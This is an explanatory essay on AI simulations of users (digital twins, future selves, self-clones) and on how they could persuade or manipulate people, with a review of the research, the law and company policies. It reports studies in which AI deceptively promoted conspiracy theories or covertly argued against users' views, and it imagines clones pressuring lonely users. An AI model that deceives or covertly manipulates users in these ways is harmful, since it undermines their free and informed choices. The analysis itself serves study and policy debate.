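The details that make a simulated future convincing also make it less probable. Suppose a simulated older self mentions a specialty, a city, a marriage, two children and a house by the sea, and each has an independent 60% chance of coming true. The chance that all five come true is about 8%. Yet the user hears only this one possible life, described confidently as a memory.

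*LifeSentence* also shows how easily a model can work backwards from an ending. Liu and colleagues tested their model by giving it a person's history up to age 25 and one real event from around age 65, and it filled in the forty years between. A university or an employer could instead supply an ending that suited its own interests, and the story leading to it might sound just as natural.

### Speaking for a patient who can't

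Some ethicists want a digital twin to advise on medical treatment. When a patient can't decide, relatives usually have to work out what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. They get it wrong in about a third of cases, according to a systematic review that *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites. Most people leave no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that existing instructions often don't cover the decision at hand.

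*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to predict a patient's choice from surveys of people with similar characteristics. Critics objected that this ignores the patient's own reasons. For example, an 80-year-old widow may refuse a ventilator for reasons unrelated to her age or widowhood.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to train a language model on the individual patient's data, which could include the patient's own writing. They hope the model would predict the patient's wishes better than relatives do and relieve relatives of sole responsibility for the decision. Supporters compare the tool to a "digital psychological twin" in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, where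 they address every published criticism they know of. They conclude that some of the criticisms have weight but none shows that the tool shouldn't be developed.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the opposing view in its title ("P4" is short for the personalised predictor). One possible argument for this view is that the predictor is unnecessary if the patient wrote clearly about the treatment, because the family can read that themselves. Otherwise, the model may be unhelpful because it has to extrapolate from posts about unrelated subjects such as football and holidays, perhaps written years before the illness.

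The dilemma overlooks patients who have left thousands of scattered remarks. No relative has time to read them all, but a model could find the relevant ones. However, in the twin study by Peng and colleagues, personal data barely improved accuracy over demographics alone. If the same is true of treatment choices, the personalised tool would lose most of its advantage over the survey-based one. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people, so the tool might serve a hospital's poorer patients worse.

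Researchers could test the predictor on patients who can still speak for themselves. They would ask each patient about a set of treatments and compare the answers with predictions from the personal model, the survey-based model and a close relative. If the personal model were no more accurate than the relative, there would be little reason to consult it.

### "You would agree with this on reflection"

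*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A self-clone that tells its user "you would agree with this on reflection" conflates the two.

As a forecast, the sentence goes well beyond the evidence. All the twin studies above compare twins with answers people gave, usually in the middle of a long questionnaire. None compares them with what people thought after a week of reflection and a talk with someone who disagreed. A developer could cite the score of 0.85 to support "you would probably say yes to this survey question", but not to support a claim about what you would think on reflection.

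A system can truthfully cite what it knows about a person: "In March you told me you didn't want to manage people, and this job is mostly managing people." If someone has tested it on similar questions, it can also report its accuracy alongside a baseline. For example, the best twins in the later study by Park and colleagues matched people's survey answers about 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a model given only demographic information. To be truthful about a choice of career or partner, a system would usually have to say that nobody has tested it on such questions.

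Even a correct forecast that someone would agree with advice wouldn't show that the advice is good, because people can come to agree with bad advice if they hear enough one-sided argument for it. Telling someone that they would agree may also make them more likely to agree, as the experiments with altered survey answers suggest. The twin studies didn't test for this because participants never saw what their twins had said. Unlike an unconscious patient, a user can be asked directly, so the system can give its reasons, leave the user time to think, and then ask whether they agree.

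## Who might misuse this, and how does it compare with ordinary AI persuasion?

A chatbot that tells its user "you would agree with this on reflection" may only be overconfident. But someone who wants the user's money, vote or obedience could deliberately make it say this, or use a picture or video of the user for the same purpose.

### Images nobody asked for

In January 2025, an Instagram user found a slideshow in his feed that showed him standing in a maze of mirrors. Meta, which owns Instagram, had generated it. 404 Media's *Instagram Begins Randomly Showing Users AI-Generated Images of Themselves* describes this as a test of a feature that puts AI images of users into their own feeds. The man complained that "Instagram is using my face on ads targeted at me," though "ads" may be too strong, since the post seems to have promoted only Meta's own image generator. He had not asked for the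 picture, but he had earlier given Meta selfies through a tool for making AI pictures of himself, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Has Started Showing AI-Generated Pictures of Users* (2025).

In *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people out*, Foley (2026) reports more recent complaints from users about photos that platforms had generated or edited without their consent. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes an AI tool that "improved" her face when she had only wanted it to add a dog. She writes that she laughed it off at first but then started seeing herself differently. This is one person's account, and it doesn't involve anyone trying to sell her something.

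Other people can make such images too. In July 2026 Meta withdrew a feature that let anyone generate new pictures of a public Instagram user by typing their username. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* explains that the feature was on by default and did not alert the people it depicted. A CNET reporter used it to put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, and the colleague did not know until somebody told her.

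People have also come across fake footage of themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that somebody had used the likeness of a woman named Loiek to make statements she "would never condone". The footage was meant for other viewers. Loiek knew she had never said these things, and she called for stricter regulation. Of these stories, only Smith's suggests that a likeness changed what its owner thought.

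### What each misuser would gain

Other misuses are easy to derive from the experiments, though that doesn't mean anyone has tried them.

A seller could show a customer an improved version of herself to make her want something, or a ruined version to frighten her. The self-endorsement experiments suggest that the improved version might make her like a brand more. The ruined version resembles the sun-damaged selfies that medical students showed to Brazilian pupils, but those pictures illustrated a well-established risk, and the remedy was sunscreen. A skin clinic could show whatever damage helped sell its treatments, and the customer would have no way to check a picture of her future face.

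Political campaigns could blend a candidate's face with each voter's, as researchers did before the 2004 US election. They could also show a voter living comfortably under one party and in poverty under the other. The second is an ordinary campaign promise with the voter's face added, and most voters would probably treat it as one.

A recruiter for an extreme group could show a lonely young man a version of himself with comrades and a purpose. We can only guess whether that would work, but AI can already spread the beliefs such groups depend on without any picture. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, belief in the theory rose substantially.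 People also trusted AI more after these conversations than after ones in which it argued against the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened the effect, and later corrections reversed it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

An abusive partner could fabricate events from a victim's past, for example by making a video of a drunken outburst that never happened. He might want her to feel guilty, or to doubt her own mind and rely on his account of events. A partner usually knows what she remembers poorly and can keep bringing up the video for months, which would probably make it more convincing.

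Unlike the other misuses, misuse by interrogators is only partly hypothetical, because American police already lie about evidence. Spoken lies and bluffs can be enough to get a confession, so the main effect of a forged video may be to make more innocent people believe they are guilty.

Companion apps earn money when users keep coming back. An app could have someone's self-clone tell them how much "we" need these conversations, or have their future self credit the app for a happy life. Clones don't seem to be unusually engaging, since people in the experiment by Shirvani and colleagues were no more engaged with them than with a counsellor chatbot. A company might place more value on what people confide in their clones.

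A clone could also influence its owner indirectly. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, interviewed 32 people about clones that would post and chat on their owners' behalf. They found that people would tend to act more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. If so, a company might make owners a little more outgoing, or a little keener on shopping, by making their clones that way. This is weak evidence because the interviews were mostly about hypothetical products.

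### Two warnings about commercial use

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, worries about virtual salespeople that appear through smart glasses and subtly copy the customer's face, voice and gestures. Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, thinks this would exploit the trust people place in relatives who look like them. The glasses could also track the customer's expression, gaze and pulse, and the software could use these readings to adjust its sales pitch until it worked. He wants regulators to ban both the copying and this feedback loop.

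The chapter makes this argument without reporting an experiment of its own. The best support for the claim about faces comes from the experiments with blended candidates, which found only a limited effect. The feedback loop seems more worrying, and it would work just as well with a stranger's face.

In *Human Digital Thought Clones*, Truby and Brown (2021) write about a clone that its subject never meets. They argue that advertisers are moving towards a model of each consumer, built from all the data available about them. They call this the commercial "Holy Grail" and want more countries to pass laws like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In Liu and colleagues' summary of the argument, having such a clone would be like having access to the consumer's thoughts.

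The motive is plausible, but the digital twins that researchers have tested are far from perfect at predicting individuals, especially in new situations. A shop's purchase records may predict what a customer will buy next better than a twin would. A company can also profit from weak forecasts across millions of customers while learning very little about any one of them.

### What AI achieves without your face

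To judge how much danger a likeness adds, we need to know how persuasive AI is without one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public chat by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The table shows how much further they moved towards the persuader's side than people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

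| Persuader | Extra shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

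The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

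Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate money. They recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

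All these people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

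That single conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which chance could easily explain. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, detected an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from the covert argument, compared with 0.36 from the open conversation. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift straight after the conversation. It is a change in the share of people, so it isn't comparable with the 13 points on Hackenburg's scale.

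The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its position on basic income. Four in ten users never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did bring up basic income, it usually said little. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

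Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that wanted a self-clone to push its owner towards a product would likewise have to raise the subject rarely or get caught.

The gap between experiments and ordinary life also appears in AI persuasion generally. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees no evidence of comparable influence outside such studies, even though every campaign has access to the technology.

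### Personalised advertising in the field

Advertisers don't have to wait for a customer to bring up the subject, so their experiments are a better guide to what sellers could achieve. In *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, Zaino describes an experiment in which researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy worked with an Indian online retailer to send WhatsApp advertisements to more than 21,000 customers. Some got a video of an AI spokesperson whose script drew on their purchases, some got a personalised image with text, and the rest got a video that was the same for everyone.

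The personalised video had a click-through rate 9.4% higher than the personalised image and 6.5% higher than the generic video. The second figure is a better measure of the effect of personalisation, because both groups watched a video. Each customer saw only one advertisement, and the researchers warn that the novelty may have attracted people. People who click on an advertisement also often don't buy the product.

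El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues found no such benefit on Meta's platforms in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*. They used language models to write ads for a newspaper article, tailored to men, women, young adults or older adults in the United Kingdom. The tailored ads did not get significantly more likes, comments, shares or saves than a general one, and some got fewer. In a survey, older adults thought their peers would prefer the one style that significantly reduced older people's engagement. This is a reason for caution about the self-endorsement experiments, because many of them asked people how much they liked a brand and whether they would buy it.

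Neither result is conclusive. Meta's software chooses which users see each advertisement, so the groups weren't truly random, and tailoring a text to "women" is crude compared with using someone's purchase history. But in political research, Argyle (2025) also found little evidence that messages customised by AI persuade people much more than a single generic one.

Neither advertising experiment used the viewer's own face. The closest comparison is the pension experiment in Mexico, where inviting people to take a selfie and see an aged version of it slightly increased the share who made a one-time contribution.

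### How much danger does the likeness add?

There is little reason to expect that a person's own face would greatly strengthen an argument. If it did, adding one to a chatbot that can already shift support by 21 points would be alarming. Hackenburg's AI persuaded people with information, which a familiar face doesn't supply. People's own cloned voices did not clearly beat a stranger's voice or plain text, and a future self that talked did about as well as one that typed. The largest differences between self and stranger come from exercise experiments with a few dozen students, in which the simulated figures demonstrated an activity and didn't argue for anything.

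Hackenburg and colleagues note, however, that their persuaders were all strangers, and that messages from people one already knows can be unusually effective. A good double might earn some of that trust. It could also help start conversations, which the covert chatbot struggled to do. Many people would stop scrolling to look at themselves, though the Instagram case suggests that some would be more annoyed than intrigued. To test whether a double is more persuasive, researchers could have the same AI make the same case through the user's own face, a stranger's face and plain text, then check people's views again some months later.

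The danger is much greater when someone passes a simulation off as fact. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. A person can answer a bad argument for basic income, but the students who saw themselves take money from the bank in a doctored clip had only their own memory to set against it, and most of them gave in.

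Labels should matter more for fabricated evidence than for arguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the label made policy messages no less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. That makes sense if participants were judging the arguments, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. A video of a theft, by contrast, proves nothing once the viewer knows it's fake. However, Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfake confessions influenced many viewers who had read a warning, so a label is unlikely to remove the whole effect.

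It is harder to say whether an AI future self is deceptive. Users know that it is a simulation, but they may still take the life it describes as a forecast. A college that wanted more students could show applicants only simulations of themselves as happy graduates, without lying about the present. The likeness may add little to that message. The deception would be in presenting an invented outcome as a probable one.

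Using a simulation of someone to persuade them probably adds a small danger to ordinary AI persuasion if they know it is a simulation and who made it, but a serious one if they take it as a record of what they did or a reliable forecast of what they will become. The first claim is less certain because it rests mostly on small studies of older, cruder simulations.

### Who is most exposed?

Children seem to have more trouble than adults telling a simulation from a real event, and adolescents sign false confessions more readily. Children are also less able to recognise a sales pitch, and may have nobody to ask if a parent is showing them the video.

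People in a crisis may be looking for what a simulation offers, such as proof that things will get better or somebody who understands them. That could help them, but it also gives whoever writes the script a lot of influence. People in a crisis may also be less able to cope with an unpleasant picture of themselves. Even a supportive message about a failure seemed to encourage self-blame when people heard it in their own cloned voice. Showing someone who already feels worthless a ruined version of themselves could harm them even if it never persuades them to buy or believe anything.

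People who distrust their memory lack the main defence against fabricated evidence. They include some people with mental illness or dementia, and victims whose partners have spent years telling them they imagine things. Talking to someone else who was there may help them most, as it helped the siblings who falsely remembered a balloon ride. But an abusive partner who has isolated a victim from her friends and family has also removed the people who could tell her that the video is wrong.

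## What do the law and AI companies' rules forbid?

Most laws about a person's face or voice are written for cases where the harm comes from showing it to somebody else. A fake endorsement misleads a celebrity's fans, and a fake nude humiliates its subject in front of other people. If a company makes a picture of you and shows it only to you, it deceives nobody else and doesn't damage your reputation, so these laws often don't apply. Rules on manipulation, advertising and personal data come closer to covering this case.

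Suppose a lender takes a customer's profile photo, ages her face by twenty years and makes her look haggard. It shows the picture only to her, with the caption "This is what debt will do to you" and an offer to combine her debts into one new loan.

### Likeness and data-protection law

In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving people a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, voice and body. It would apply against anyone who makes such an imitation available to the public without consent, which the lender has not done.

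In the United States, likeness law comes mainly from the states. Tennessee's law, which the ELVIS Act extended to voices in 2024, explicitly limits its advertising rule to uses directed at people other than the person depicted. New York requires written consent before a company uses someone's picture or voice in advertising and has no such exception, so a customer shown a simulation of themselves might have a claim there. A court would have to decide whether an advertisement shown only to that customer counts. At the federal level, the Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with publishing intimate images. The NO FAKES Act, a bill senators reintroduced that year, would create a national right over digital replicas.

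Data-protection law fits the example better, because it covers making the picture as well as showing it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the lender needs a lawful basis for using the photo and has to tell the customer what it is doing. If she supplied the photo for one purpose, the lender can't reuse it for an incompatible one. She can also stop any use of her data for direct marketing by objecting. The regulation protects biometric data more strictly, but only when a company processes it to identify someone, so ageing a photo may not qualify. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint or a scan of their facial geometry.

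These laws give people some control over who uses their face. Once someone has agreed, though, the laws do much less to limit what a company may try to make them do by using it.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative uses of AI, regardless of whose face they involve. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator has to show that someone sold or used an AI system that employs a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The regulator must also show that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially or has that effect, and that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

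The customer can see the lender's picture, so it isn't subliminal, but it could still be manipulative. The Commission understands manipulation as exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses in a way that undermines free choice. The ban could apply even if the customer knows that the lender wants to influence her, because it also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The caption could also make the picture deceptive, because it presents the face as a consequence of debt when the lender decided how haggard to make it.

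Distortion is harder to establish. The technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator can act before this happens, but it needs good reason to think the system could cause it. The experiments with aged faces would not help the regulator much, because the lender could point to the Mexican pension trial and fairly call its picture a mild nudge. However, the Commission allows regulators to consider the effect on a particular person when a message is highly personalised, and a picture that barely influences most customers might frighten one of them into signing.

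Whether the ban applies then depends largely on the loan. If it carries a ruinous interest rate, the financial harm could easily be significant, especially if it is lasting and hard to reverse. If the loan is cheaper than the customer's existing debts, she may end up better off, and the same picture and caption would be outside the ban. The Commission's examples of permitted systems even include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to their health is greater.

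The next ban, Article 5(1)(b), is more promising if the lender targets people already in financial trouble. It covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the Commission says over-indebtedness can count. The regulator would still have to show material distortion of the customer's behaviour and significant harm, but not that the advertisement appreciably impaired the customer's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness and grief-like grievances don't count, since anyone may experience them. A companion app that used a self-clone to exploit a lonely user would therefore be prohibited only if it fell under the general ban on manipulation.

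The largest fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. Ordinary consumer law may be more practical to use against the lender. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm, and a seller can break it even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading.

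### What a label has to tell people

Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires openness about AI whether or not anyone is harmed. As the title of Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) indicates, the package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left these duties in place. The only extension gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output in a machine-readable form. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that this marking duty and a new ban on intimate deepfakes both took effect that day.

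The company that provides the AI system is responsible for the invisible mark. A business that uses the system to make a deepfake must separately label it in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. The lender therefore could not rely on its image generator's watermark.

It is less clear whether the aged face is a deepfake. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people or things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish authenticity from truthfulness, which concerns whether the content is factually correct. The customer knows that the picture isn't a real photograph of her in twenty years, but she may still believe the forecast. The definition can apply even if the lender doesn't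 intend to deceive her, and the lighter rules for art and satire exclude content that is plainly just commercial.

A cautious lender would therefore label the picture, but the label would do little for the customer. The lender has to disclose that AI generated or altered the picture, which she had probably guessed, but not that it chose the hollow cheeks or has no evidence that her debts will cause them.

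Anyone who provides a future-self or self-clone chatbot must make sure users know by the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice is usually enough, but it expects reminders where people may become attached, as with AI companions, or where they are vulnerable or seeking financial or health advice. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. These rules don't prevent a character from saying "I'm you from 30 years in the future" and describing an invented career, as long as the user knows that an AI is speaking.

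The labelling duty also leaves out some of the people most likely to misuse a likeness. It doesn't cover individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, and the Commission's examples of exempt activity include making deepfakes of members of one's own household. An abusive partner who fabricates a video of a drunken outburst might therefore be exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, criminal activity never counts as purely personal, so he couldn't rely on the exemption if the abuse were a crime, but a labelling rule is unlikely to deter him anyway. The software company must mark the video even when he doesn't have to label it. That could help the victim prove the video is fake, but only if she thinks to check and the mark survives.

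Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt too. An experimenter could repeat the doctored gambling study with unlabeled AI video, subject to research ethics and data-protection rules.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Anyone can complain to a regulator. The Commission's guidelines on both articles are its own reading of the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

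### Police who lie about evidence

Kassin and colleagues write that American courts seldom exclude a confession because police used psychological tricks to get it, even deceptive ones. In the leading case, *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court let a murder suspect's confession stand even though officers had falsely told him that his cousin had confessed. Judges are supposed to weigh all the circumstances, including the suspect's age and intelligence, how long the questioning lasted and whether officers made threats or promises. If a trial judge wrongly admits an involuntary confession, an appeal court can still uphold the conviction if it finds the error harmless.

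Courts have been warier of forged evidence than of spoken lies, but they disagree about whether its use should automatically rule out a confession. In *State v. Cayward*, Florida police produced two fake laboratory reports that appeared to link a 19-year-old to the killing of his young niece. A state appeal court excluded his confession in 1989, partly because it worried that a forged report could end up in the files and later be mistaken for a real one. In 2003 a New Jersey court excluded a confession that police had obtained with a fake recording in which an officer played an eyewitness. Courts in Nevada and Virginia rejected an automatic ban on forged reports in the 1990s and considered instead whether the confession was voluntary overall.

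The Florida court's worry applies at least as strongly to an AI video of the suspect, which is easy to copy and may be hard to tell from genuine footage. But other courts may not agree, and by the time anyone objects to the forgery, the suspect may already believe it.

Since 2021, several states have restricted police from deceiving young suspects. Courts in Illinois and Oregon, the first states to do this, now presume that a confession by someone under 18 is inadmissible if officers knowingly used false information to get it, although prosecutors can try to overcome the presumption. Illinois gives the same protection to people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. Utah also restricts lying to children during interrogation, and since July 2024 California has barred officers from using deception when they question anyone aged 17 or under in custody. These laws protect some of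 the people most likely to confess falsely, but they would not help an exhausted 19-year-old like the one in the Florida case.

English police have less freedom to lie. No statute bans lying outright, but judges must exclude a confession unless prosecutors show that it wasn't obtained through oppression or anything likely to make it unreliable. They can also exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair. In *R v Mason*, police falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on glass from a petrol bomb. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 1987 and particularly criticized the lie to the solicitor.

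Under the EU's labelling rules, police don't have to label a deepfake if the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission gives the example of an AI video that simulates events that never happened. The authorising law must specify the purpose and include safeguards. The exception removes only the duty to disclose, so it doesn't itself permit police to show a suspect a fabricated video of himself. Whether they may deceive a suspect, and whether a court can use any resulting confession, still depends on national rules.

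Newer rules on AI-made evidence mainly cover what is presented in court. In 2025 the committee responsible for the US federal rules of evidence published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. A Louisiana law passed the same year requires lawyers to take reasonable care to check that their evidence is genuine. Neither measure covers a video that detectives show a suspect but never offer at trial, so a jury that hears the resulting confession might never learn what prompted it.

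Kassin and colleagues recommend banning police from presenting any false evidence. The ban would cover forged videos without mentioning AI, as well as the spoken lies that have been enough to get confessions in many real cases. They also want police to record every interrogation of a suspect in full, which about 30 American states already require for at least some crimes. The recording would let a judge see what officers showed the suspect and how he reacted.

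### What AI companies forbid

AI companies revise their rules more often than legislatures revise laws. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic documents described below date from December 2024 to January 2026.

Most of the rules on likenesses concern consent and deception. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using someone's image or voice without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibits impersonating someone without disclosure in order to deceive. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, prohibits customers from copying a voice without the speaker's consent or another legal right, and requires people to verify their own voice before it creates a professional clone.

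These rules would apply to an employer who fabricated footage of a worker stealing, since she hasn't agreed to it and he wants her to believe it's real. They are much less useful against the lender if the customer uploaded the selfie herself and the picture is labeled, because she has consented to the use of her face and nobody is claiming the picture is real.

Rules on manipulation fit self-clones better, because they concern what an AI does to the person using it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should not steer users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, bars Claude from using persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It lets companies that build products on Claude customise its behaviour, but not turn it against users' basic interests, for example by having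 it create false urgency or exploit their emotions. A self-clone that told a lonely user "we can't manage without these conversations" to get her to renew her subscription would probably break that rule.

An AI future self is a harder case, because the constitution distinguishes Claude's sincere claims from lines it performs in a role. If a user asks to meet herself at 50, the invented children and house by the sea are part of a performance she requested. The advice is harder to call a performance if the character tells her to accept a job and claims to know how things turned out. She may take this seriously even though Claude is still playing the role. The danger is greater if a university or an employer wrote the character.

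None of these provisions mentions showing people their own likeness, or says that agreeing to have a likeness made means agreeing to be persuaded by it. In practice, though, companies ask for consent once, when they collect the face or voice, and don't ask again when the purpose changes. With Gemini's avatars, for example, someone who lends their likeness to a friend has agreed to let the friend generate videos of them. The friend could then try to persuade them by sending a video of them happily following the friend's advice.

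The European Commission comes closer to treating consent to influence as separate from consent to data use. For example, it doesn't consider an AI system manipulative for using subliminal techniques to help people learn a language, if the system is open about this and users freely choose it. Only ticking a box to create an avatar isn't equivalent, because the language learners have agreed to the technique as well as to the use of their data.

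## What should an AI system refuse, and what should it allow with limits?

A smoker who asks an AI system to show him his face at 60 has agreed to both the technique and the use of his photograph. Suppose his insurer instead sends him the same picture unasked, with a link to a course on quitting. In both cases the picture works by frightening him, and neither case has to involve a lie. Whether either use is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

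### When is a frightening picture manipulative?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main accounts of manipulation, some of which treat it as a kind of trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Some fear suits a smoker's situation, so an accurate portrait isn't manipulative on this account, whoever sends it. An exaggerated portrait misleads him even if he asked for it. However, he probably knows that a portrait he requested is an image model's guess, but he may assume that one from his insurer is based on medical data.

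Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether manipulators must know that their reasons are bad. Claudia Mills argues that they knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones, so an insurer that sincerely believed in its exaggerated portrait would be mistaken rather than manipulative. Jason Hanna's test is whether the reasons are in fact bad, whatever the sender thinks.

Others say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine. It wouldn't cover either portrait, because the smoker can look at both and think about them. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which would cover both portraits. But it would also cover graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and these don't seem obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new.

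Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The smoker knows what his own portrait is for. The insurer's purpose is fairly plain too, but its method may be hidden. If the insurer generated twenty versions of his face and sent him the type that had most frightened similar customers, he couldn't tell that from the picture. This definition doesn't easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which seem manipulative although the victim can see what is happening.

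Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Both portraits play on vanity, since they show wrinkles, which matter much less than lung cancer. But the smoker is using his own vanity to resist his craving for cigarettes, while the insurer is using it to get a response. Robert Goodin's test helps explain why this difference matters. He asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person it affects. The portrait the smoker requested does not go against his will, and the insurer's might not either if he wants to quit.

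Under these accounts, the insurer's portrait is not manipulative just because nobody asked for it. If it is accurate and openly promotes a useful course of action, it resembles a public health warning. It may still be wrong, because the insurer may infringe a customer's rights by using a photograph from his file to frighten him. Sophie Gibert argues that even wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right.

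Accounts of manipulation that require an intention to mislead fit AI badly. A program that tests thousands of portraits and keeps those with the most clicks could select manipulative ones without anyone planning it. Michael Klenk's account covers this case because it counts influence as manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method shows people real reasons to act. By that standard, an insurer that looked only at clicks would be manipulating its customers, even if its portraits happened to be accurate.

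### Does a vivid picture correct a mistake?

Defenders of aged portraits can argue that the smoker's judgement is already distorted because, although he knows the risks, an illness decades away feels as if it will happen to somebody else. On this view, the picture helps him give that illness the weight it deserves, which by Noggle's ideals would be the opposite of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues make a similar case for AI future selves, citing research that people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

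The same research also gives reason to worry about vivid simulations. People overestimate how long success will please them and how long misfortune will hurt, partly because they concentrate on one feature of the future and forget that they will adapt. A simulation of the user as a contented professor or a ruined debtor draws even more attention to one feature, so it could make both overestimates worse. People also fail to imagine futures that nobody illustrates for them, and whoever commissions the simulation chooses which of those futures they get help imagining.

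A designer can do harm by deliberately picking one way of presenting a choice, even if every way favours something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

The defence is strongest for smoking, where the harm is well established and quitting is clearly the better choice. It is much weaker for a choice between law and medicine, because nobody knows which of the two futures the user is failing to appreciate.

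### Six questions about a request

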